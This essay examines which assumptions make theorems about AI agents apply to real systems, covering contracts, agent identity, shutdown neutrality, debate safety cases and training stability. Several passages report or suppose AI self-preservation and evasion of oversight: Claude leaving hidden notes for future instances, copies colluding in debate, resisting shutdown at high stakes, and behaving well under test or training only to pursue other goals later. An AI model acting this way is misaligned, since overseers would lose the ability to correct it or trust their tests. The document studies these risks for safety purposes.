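The power-seeking theorems leave an agent's goals open but specify what it can do. Economists have studied the opposite case, in which an employer knows a worker wants money but doesn't know all the ways the worker could do the job. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that the contract with the best guarantee is then linear, meaning it pays the worker a fixed share of whatever the work produces.

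Suppose the employer knows of one method, which produces $100 and takes effort that the worker counts as a $16 loss. With a 40% share, this method leaves the worker with 0.4 × 100 − 16 = $24. The worker will switch to another method only if it leaves them at least as well off, so it must produce at least $60 on average, 40% of which is $24. The employer then keeps at least $36 on average. No other share guarantees the employer as much. A flat bonus of $40 for producing $50 or more would also cost the employer $40 when the worker uses the known method. But if the worker had an effortless way to produce exactly $50, they would use it, and the employer would be left with $10.

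This assumption about abilities is unusually weak, which would make it very useful for AI systems, whose abilities often surprise their developers. But *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that Carroll's result assumes that no available action could severely harm the employer. Suppose the worker can take a gamble that earns $200 half the time and loses the employer $1 million the other half. If the worker's pay can't go below zero, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × $200 = $40 to the worker, which is more than $24, so the worker takes it. The employer loses about $500,000 on average.

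Actions like this matter most for AI agents, so UK AISI doesn't want to exclude them. One open problem it lists is how to find the best arrangement when reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful. Making the agent share the losses would help if the agent were a worker with a million dollars to lose. Developers could imitate this by giving an AI system very negative rewards in training, but the contract works only if the agent wants its pay, and a trained system doesn't necessarily want reward.

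### Which thing is the agent?

The law settles who is bound when a company signs a contract, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. This is also a problem for theorems, because anyone stating a theorem about an agent's preferences and beliefs has to decide what has them. It could be a set of weights, one running instance of those weights, a role that a prompt assigns, or a team of instances working together.

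In a debate, the same weights can play both the prover and its opponent. The proof treats the debaters as players with opposite interests, so the wish to win has to come from the role. If the two instances shared some other goal, such as getting a false answer accepted, the opponent could let the prover win. The theorem assumes that each instance cares only about the debate, so it would fail for instances that act on goals they share through their weights. UK AISI lists how to define independence between models in proposals like this as another open problem. In tests, a model's rationality changed with its assigned role, which suggests that roles matter in practice, but not that the role alone determines how the model behaves.

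The number of players can depend on this choice too. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Clifton gives, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. A player loses less by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

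Now suppose that both players are instances of the same AI system. If we treat the weights as a single agent that makes one choice for both instances, it should cooperate, because each instance then loses 1 instead of 2. Meulemans and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which each instance treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If an instance thinks that the other will match its choice with probability p, it expects to lose 3 − 2p by cooperating and 2p by defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 3/4. A proof that rational agents defect would therefore hold if the instances regard their choices as unrelated, but not if they regard themselves as near-copies.

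Shutdown guarantees have the same weakness. Hadfield and Koh report that Claude, when it expected to lose its memory during a safety test, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. An instance could be neutral in Thornley's sense about when it stops running, but still care how many paperclips exist after it stops. If it can give up one paperclip to write notes that help keep its weights in service, and later instances then make five more, the notes add four paperclips overall whether it stops early or late. Neutrality therefore gives it no reason not to write them. The guarantee covers only the instance, which won't sacrifice paperclips to avoid its own shutdown but will sacrifice them to prevent the retirement of its weights.

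Teams of agents add a further complication, and they may become the normal case. Genewein and colleagues expect that a single superintelligent system might consist of millions of instances. Even if every instance has transitive preferences, the team can vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A. A theorem that assumes transitivity could therefore apply to each instance but not to the team.

With theorems about performance, the reverse can happen, and a team can meet a requirement that none of its members meets. Suppose a theorem requires an agent to fail at most 25% of the time, and three instances each fail 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and they decide by majority vote, the team fails only about 22% of the time, so the theorem covers it. The team's choices might then reveal an accurate model of the world that no single instance has. But Hadfield and Koh warn that copies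 of one system tend to make the same mistakes. If the three instances always err together, the team also fails 30% of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

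## How should assumptions be chosen when future systems are unknown?

Every assumption discussed so far fails for some agent that somebody could build. Anyone relying on a theorem therefore has to explain why a system that doesn't exist yet would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They might argue that selection will favour systems with the assumed property, plan to test for it, or find a way to train it in. If none of these works, a theorist can try to prove the theorem from weaker assumptions.

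### Four ways to connect a theorem to a system

Coherence arguments rely on selection, since they predict that competition will remove agents that lose money through inconsistent choices. To support this prediction, we need evidence about what selection rewards in the situations the theorem covers. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how people already select among AI agents. A training loop can run many instances of a model, keep those whose actions earn rewards and drop the rest. After deployment, customers send more work to instances that finished their earlier jobs, and platforms shut out instances that break the rules.

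The paper represents all these procedures by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task, completing the task always earns a reward, even when a person watching would have wanted the agent to stop. Selection in this sandbox therefore can't favour stopping.

How often a situation comes up also matters. Suppose half of all instances have some property, and those without it are 1% less likely to survive any round of selection in which the property matters. After 100 rounds, about 73% of the instances will have the property if it matters in every round, but still only about 50% if it matters in one round in a thousand. Requests to shut down in the middle of a task may be this rare in ordinary work.

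Researchers have begun to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training setups. These measurements could replace a lot of speculation about which traits training favours. But they describe particular training runs, and a forecaster would still have to assume that other developers' future runs will be similar.

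Testing doesn't require a theory of selection, but it has to wait until a system exists. It also works better for theorems that tolerate exceptions. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 trials of that kind. But Neutrality requires that an agent never give anything up to influence its shutdown, and no number of trials could confirm that. The tester also needs evidence that the trials resemble the situations that matter, and that the system would behave the same way if it didn't think it was being tested.

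Developers who train a property into an agent, as Thornley proposes to do with POST, don't need it to arise by default, but they need evidence that their method works on large systems and that the agent has learned the intended property rather than one that produces the same behavior in training. The guarantee also covers only systems whose developers used the method, so it does little to address the risk from careless developers.

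Making a theorem more general requires a new proof rather than new data. UK AISI suggests an example from AI debate. A proof might assume that human judges' mistakes are random and tend to cancel out, while a more general theorem could assume only that the judges are wrong about some small fraction of questions, without assuming which ones. The debate protocol would then check whether reversing any set of judgements of that size could change the result and, if so, report the result as uncertain.

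Suppose a conclusion depends on a majority of 1,000 human judgements, and up to 1% of them may be wrong. If the judgements split 520 to 480, reversing ten of them can't change the majority, so the conclusion stands. If they split 505 to 495, reversing ten can change it, so the debate's result is "uncertain". The new theorem covers judges with systematic blind spots, but the debate sometimes produces no answer.

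### What makes one assumption better than another?

One criterion is coverage, the likelihood that the systems people build will belong to the agent class. It depends little on how many conceivable agents the class contains. Hardly any conceivable computer program can answer questions in English, but assuming that an AI system can do so would cover nearly all of today's leading systems.

The strength of the conclusion matters too, and it has to be about the property we care about. The world-model theorems show a lot about what a competent agent knows, but nothing about whether it will accept shutdown. It also helps if someone can check the assumption before a failure causes harm.

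No real system will satisfy an assumption perfectly, so we need to know what happens to a theorem's conclusion when the assumption is slightly false. In the world-model theorem, if an agent's failure rate d rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the bound on the error in its recovered model grows by only 6%. But if the agent always fails at even one achievable goal, the theorem no longer bounds the error.

For the paperclip agent, resisting shutdown means making one fewer paperclip but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%. A neutral agent scores allowing shutdown at 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting at 0 + 2 = 2, while an ordinary agent compares the averages, 1.2 and 1.8. An imperfectly trained agent that gives a weight of 1 − w to the neutral score and w to the average would allow shutdown unless w is above 77%. In this example, training could therefore go quite badly wrong without causing any resistance,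 but neutrality may be fragile when stakes are high.

Next, suppose a late shutdown is worth an extra 1,000 paperclips whichever option the agent picks. The neutral score is still 2 higher for allowing shutdown, but the average is now about 800 higher for resisting. The agent resists if w is above 0.25%. If we tested it only at low stakes, we could conclude that it was safe even though it would resist when the stakes were high enough.

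The last criterion is stability, or whether the property will survive more training and any changes the agent makes to itself. Competence probably will, since developers keep training for it. Gaps in an agent's preferences are less likely to last because, as Wentworth pointed out, an agent has no reason of its own to protect them.

Some of the assumptions compare as follows:

| Assumption | What it supports | How to check it | Effect of a small violation | Effect of later training |
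|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximisation | Predictions of choices, if we know the goal | Look for inconsistent choices | May reverse close decisions | Probably strengthens it in familiar situations |
| Neutrality about shutdown | No costly resistance | Offer the agent a longer run at a price | Little at low stakes, possibly resistance at high stakes | Weakens it if rewards favour longer runs |
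| Competence at deep goals | Accurate knowledge of the environment | Compare success rates with the best possible | Slight, unless the agent always fails at some goal | Probably strengthens it |
| Human answers that never mislead | Deference to a human | Compare people's answers with what they later say they wanted | No deference when the AI is confident enough | Unclear |

How much each criterion matters depends on the theorem's use. A forecaster most needs an assumption that covers a wide range of possible systems, while a developer who wants a guarantee needs one that is easy to check and likely to keep holding.

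### From a credence to a lower bound

Coverage and strength can be combined in a simple calculation. If c is our credence that a system satisfies a theorem's assumptions, and s is the lowest chance of safe behaviour that the theorem allows for agents in its class, then

P(the system is safe) ≥ c × s.

Suppose one theorem guarantees safety under its assumptions, and our credence in those assumptions is 0.3. This gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the probability of safety. If another theorem allows up to a 10% chance of failure, but our credence in its assumptions is 0.8, the lower bound is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The theorem with the weaker conclusion gives a higher bound here as long as our credence in its assumptions is above one third.

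These are lower bounds because systems outside the class may be safe too. If we thought half of them were, our credence in safety would be 0.65 using the first theorem and 0.82 using the second. But neither theorem supports the increase, so we would need other evidence for it.

The calculation is correct if "10% failure" means the chance of a failure over the system's whole life. If it means the chance of a failure in each important decision, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through ten decisions without a failure is only about 35%. The lower bound is then 0.28, and the stricter theorem does slightly better.

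Several theorems can support the same conclusion. Suppose there are two that ensure safety, and we have a credence of 0.5 in each set of assumptions. The chance that at least one of them covers the system is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose two theorems about AI agents rest on different sets of assumptions, and each set has a 0.5 probability of holding for a future system. The probability that at least one theorem applies is 0.5 if the two sets hold in exactly the same cases, 0.75 if they are independent, and 1 if they can't both hold. In the first case, the second theorem adds nothing. A researcher choosing what to prove next may therefore do better to look for a theorem that covers different systems, even unlikely ones, than to find another proof about the same kind of agent. For example, two guarantees that both depend on training having worked as intended will cover many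 of the same cases.

All these figures could be misleading if the assumptions fail mostly in the most capable systems. Suppose people build 100 advanced systems and 80 of them satisfy some assumption. If we know nothing else about a system, a credence of 0.8 that it satisfies the assumption is reasonable. But if the 20 exceptions are the most capable systems, a theorem that relies on the assumption covers none of the systems that could do the most damage. If those 20 account for 95% of the expected harm, the theorem addresses at most 5% of it.

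We can expect some assumptions to be less likely to hold for more capable agents, because these agents are better at telling tests from real use, finding loopholes such as a decoy shutdown button, and changing themselves. Other assumptions, including competence and perhaps consistency, are more likely to hold for capable systems. We should therefore estimate separately how likely an assumption is to hold for the most capable systems, although we know least about them.

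### Is idealised theory worth pursuing?

Some researchers think we should understand ideal agents before we try to guarantee anything about real ones. The best-known example is the work on "highly reliable agent designs" at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know how an agent could reason well and behave as intended even in situations its programmers had never imagined.

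They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. They describe an experiment in which a search program meant to design an oscillator used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant. A system much more intelligent than its designers might find far stranger solutions, and mistakes could be catastrophic.

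Soares and Fallenstein therefore want to understand exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They think researchers can work on the first question before anyone builds the system, and they use chess as an analogy. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but the idea of a tree of moves helps explain why practical shortcuts work. The idea was not obvious beforehand, and in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because a chess move, unlike a step in arithmetic, does not follow necessarily from the one before it.

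A theory can be useful without resembling the systems that people eventually build. In a reply to reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, a MIRI researcher accepted that advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be based on logic. But any such system will have to manage uncertainty without having time to work out all the consequences of what it knows, and a theory of how to do this could make it easier to design systems that people understand.

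Supporters and critics of this work have often disagreed about its goals. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments for it in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*. The most modest is that the research may teach us something useful about safety. A stronger argument, made by several MIRI researchers, is that people are too confused about agency to make AI safe and that theory can reduce this confusion, much as people needed calculus and Newton's laws before they could send a rocket to the Moon. A third is that a precise theory would let people build a safe agent from the ground up. The most ambitious is that such a theory would let people predict roughly what any agent will do, even if the agent is an incomprehensible network produced by training.

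Rice and Manheim compare the difference between building agents and predicting them to the difference between "there exists" and "for all". A builder needs a theory that covers at least one useful agent, while a predictor needs a theory that covers whatever agents anyone builds. A small agent class could be enough for the builder if at least one useful member isn't too expensive to build. According to Rice and Manheim, no MIRI researcher seems to have justified the research as a way to predict arbitrary agents, though some critics have attributed that aim to MIRI and Wentworth has adopted it.

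Critics object to both the theory and its use. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to build further theories on. Christiano suspects good reasoning is messy. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the work for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI doesn't seem to have been applied to real systems, and worried that a full theory of this kind would demand too much of any practical system. Others think studying existing machine learning systems may reduce confusion just as well. The researcher Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because it might help people build powerful AI sooner.

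The critics were right about timing, since the most capable systems of 2026 are large trained networks that nobody built from a theory of rational agency. This weakens the case for building an agent from the ground up, because developers would have to abandon a method that works for one that doesn't exist yet. It weakens the argument about confusion less. For example, the agent that proves it should take $5 instead of $10 exposed a mistake that would have been easy to make in a theorem about agents that reason about themselves. But the argument is hard to test, because it is unclear how much confusion people need to remove before they can build safe systems.

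### Ideal engines and ideal reasoners

Another defence of idealised theory comes from physics. gsastry, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested that MIRI's researchers may think of an ideal reasoner as something like a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824. It has no friction and lets no heat leak away, so nobody can build one. But Carnot's reasoning leads to a limit on the efficiency of every real engine,

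1 − T_cold/T_hot,

where the temperatures are those of its heat source and its surroundings, measured from absolute zero. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work. A real one might manage 35%, and none will ever manage 51%, whether it runs on steam or petrol.

Carnot's theorem is a good example to follow when choosing assumptions, because every heat engine satisfies its assumptions and its conclusion is still precise and useful. An engineer can use it to calculate how much more efficient an engine could become, and to see that a hotter source would raise the limit.

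There may be no limit for reasoners as useful as Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Carnot's limit follows from physical laws that every engine obeys, and an engineer can calculate it from two temperatures. AIXI also provides a limit, since no agent earns a higher average reward over all the environments AIXI considers, but nobody can calculate that average. Even if someone could, a limit on how much reward an agent can earn wouldn't show whether its actions are safe.

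A closer parallel to Carnot's result would be a limit on what any overseer could learn about an agent from its behaviour. The results on predicting agents in new settings set such a limit, since they show that some questions about an agent cannot be answered from its past behaviour, however clever the observer. They need stronger assumptions about the agent than Carnot made about an engine, but developers can still use them to see which efforts would be futile.

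### Trusting what different models share

Biologists have faced a similar choice between general and realistic models. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a model can't be as general, realistic and precise as its maker would like, so the maker usually has to sacrifice one of the three. A fishery scientist may build a detailed model that makes accurate predictions for one kind of fish. A mathematician may write equations that cover all predators and prey but leave out much of what real animals do. Levins preferred to give up precision, for example by predicting only whether a population would rise or fall.

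Research on AI agents includes examples of all three strategies. An experiment on shutdown in a gridworld gives precise results about one kind of system. The theorems that count reward functions are general and precise, but they leave out how training produces goals. The claim that competition pushes AI systems towards consistency may be general and realistic, but it can't be used to predict how consistent they will become.

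Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that the trade-off isn't necessary, because qualities such as realism and generality sometimes can't vary independently. For instance, a simple model lets a population grow without limit, while a richer one adds a maximum size that the environment can support. The richer model is more realistic and also more general, because it includes the simple one as a special case. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins, whose argument started from the complexity of living systems and the severe limits of the people studying them.

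Risk-weighted expected utility partly supports both sides. It is more general than expected utility and describes many people better. It is just as precise once we know the function r that expresses an agent's attitude to risk, but a forecaster who doesn't know r can predict less than with expected utility. The trade-off between generality and precision therefore comes partly from what we don't know, and learning more about real systems could reduce it.

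Levins also proposed a way to use models that are all false. If several models make different simplifications and still lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of them. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," Levins wrote. For example, he used three quite different models to derive the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* interprets Levins's whole article as a justification for using many idealised models instead of looking for the best one.

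Orzack and Sober were sceptical of treating agreement between models as evidence that a result is true. If we don't know that at least one of the models is close to the truth, their agreement may reflect an assumption they share. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% if their errors are independent, but 20% if the errors all come from one shared assumption.

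Versions of the power-seeking theorems that assume optimal policies, retargetability or goals that fit the training data all imply that most goals favour staying switched on. But they also all assume a symmetry, treating different ways of assigning the same rewards to outcomes alike, so their agreement does little to answer someone who doubts that assumption. We learn more from Tarsney's results that don't need the symmetry, although they apply to few real choices.

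The findings on deference are more robust. Neth's robot bypasses Alice because it might misunderstand her. The AI in the partially observable game knows something the human doesn't, and bypasses her even though she never errs. A squaring agent can also stop deferring once misunderstandings become common enough. These models differ in why deference fails and how the agent decides, yet in each of them an agent that wants what the human wants will sometimes act without her permission. They share the assumption that the agent cares only about results. An agent that also cared about having permission might behave differently, so designers could aim to build one.

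### Stating assumptions in a safety case

A developer who wants to rely on a theorem has to combine it with evidence from other sources. One way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and states the evidence and assumptions behind each, which makes it easy to see which claims lack good evidence.

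UK AISI has sketched a safety case for an AI system trained to be honest through debate. It depends on four claims:

| Claim | Useful evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well | Experiments on whether training finds good strategies | A model avoids trying strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce |
| The game rewards correct answers when both sides play well | A proof, plus studies of human judges | Judges make systematic mistakes, or important arguments aren't stable |
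| The system will behave similarly after deployment | Searches for inputs that trigger bad behaviour, and continued training during use | New situations or hidden triggers |
| Being right most of the time is safe enough | An analysis of how people will use the answers | One wrong answer could cause a disaster |

The theorems about debate support only the second claim. Suppose a developer assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the four claims. The probability that all four are true is about 0.66 if they are independent, and 0.6 if at most one of them can be false. A better proof could raise the probability of the second claim to 1, but with independent claims the joint probability would still be only about 0.73, so the developer might do better to work on the other three.

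UK AISI hopes to base safety cases on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a certain property given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. A typical guarantee would be that the system is right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. UK AISI thinks that tests on current models alone may be too weak, and that formally verifying an entire AI system may be too hard. It acknowledges that nobody is close to being able to complete a safety case of this kind.

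The fourth claim is hard to defend even when ε is small. Suppose a system answers 100,000 questions, ten of them critical to safety, and gets 100 wrong, so ε is 0.1%. If the errors fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that any of the critical answers is wrong. If the system chooses where to make its mistakes, all ten can be wrong, and ε is still 0.1%. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could place them strategically. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response is decisive. That would help against occasional mistakes, but not if the model gave the same wrong answer to a critical question every time.

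Researchers can test parts of a safety case before the systems it concerns exist. UK AISI proposes one kind of experiment in which one team trains a model to have a bad goal, and another team applies the proposed safety method without knowing how the first team did it. If the bad behaviour remains, the method has failed. Success would be weaker evidence, since a goal trained into a model on purpose may be easier to remove than one the model developed by itself.

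### Will the property last?

Suppose a system satisfies a theorem's assumptions. Developers will probably keep training it and use it to help build its successors. The theorem applies to the later systems only if they satisfy the assumptions too.

The system may also consider how later training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from Apollo Research's standard tests of a language model. The model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs and that its actions could therefore shape future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely later. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and it occurred in test environments that didn't mention training or future models.

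Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. Their transcripts show that a model can consider how training will change it without anyone raising the subject. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, so that training has nothing to correct, and then pursue those goals after deployment. Since update-aware reasoning appeared only occasionally, the transcripts don't show that the model could carry out such a plan or wanted to.

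Theorems that apply retargetability to a whole training process assume that changing the rewards would change what the trained agent does. This assumption could fail if the agent can protect its goals, because it might earn the new rewards during training and then return to its earlier behavior. The same ability could make a safety guarantee last longer. If an agent cared about accepting correction and protected that goal, later training would be less likely to remove it by accident. Goal protection is therefore good only if the agent already has the right goals, which is harder to check when the agent reasons about how training will update it.

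Models that can detect tests cause a related problem. Suppose a model never breaks some assumption when it detects a test, but breaks it 10% of the time otherwise. If it detects 95% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the 0.5% figure without correcting it.

Testers can't easily correct for this by checking whether the model thinks it is in a test. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, a model's reasoning about how it was being judged could be so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test, or even in training. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model look safer. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly identifies a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but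 wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following them. In both cases, the result depends on the model's guess about what testers want as well as on the property they are trying to measure.

Højmark and Newman suspect that update-aware reasoning grew out of this kind of reasoning about rewards and tests. They recommend looking for it throughout training, not only in the finished model. A developer who had watched a model's goals form would have better evidence than one who saw only good behaviour at the end, provided the model's written reasoning reflected how it actually decided.

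There is some reason to expect the properties of today's systems to last. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in current models will have a large influence on more powerful ones. Developers present these targets as provisional, and OpenAI intends its own to apply only up to three months ahead. Even if Forethought is right, a general habit of accepting shutdown could easily pass from one model to the next without the exact indifference to shutdown that a theorem requires.

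Even a fairly stable property of a system can disappear after enough updates. If each update has a 95% chance of preserving it, the chance that it survives ten updates is about 60%. A credence of 0.8 in the assumption that the system has this property would then fall to about 0.48 unless someone checked again. A safety case should therefore state which version of a system its evidence concerns and which changes would require new tests.

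Some assumptions don't depend on the model's weights, so further training can't directly make them false. For example, an operator can make a refusal take effect automatically, or run the system on hardware that cuts its power at a fixed time. Such measures can still fail if a capable agent finds a way around them, but engineers can inspect a power switch without working out the agent's goals.
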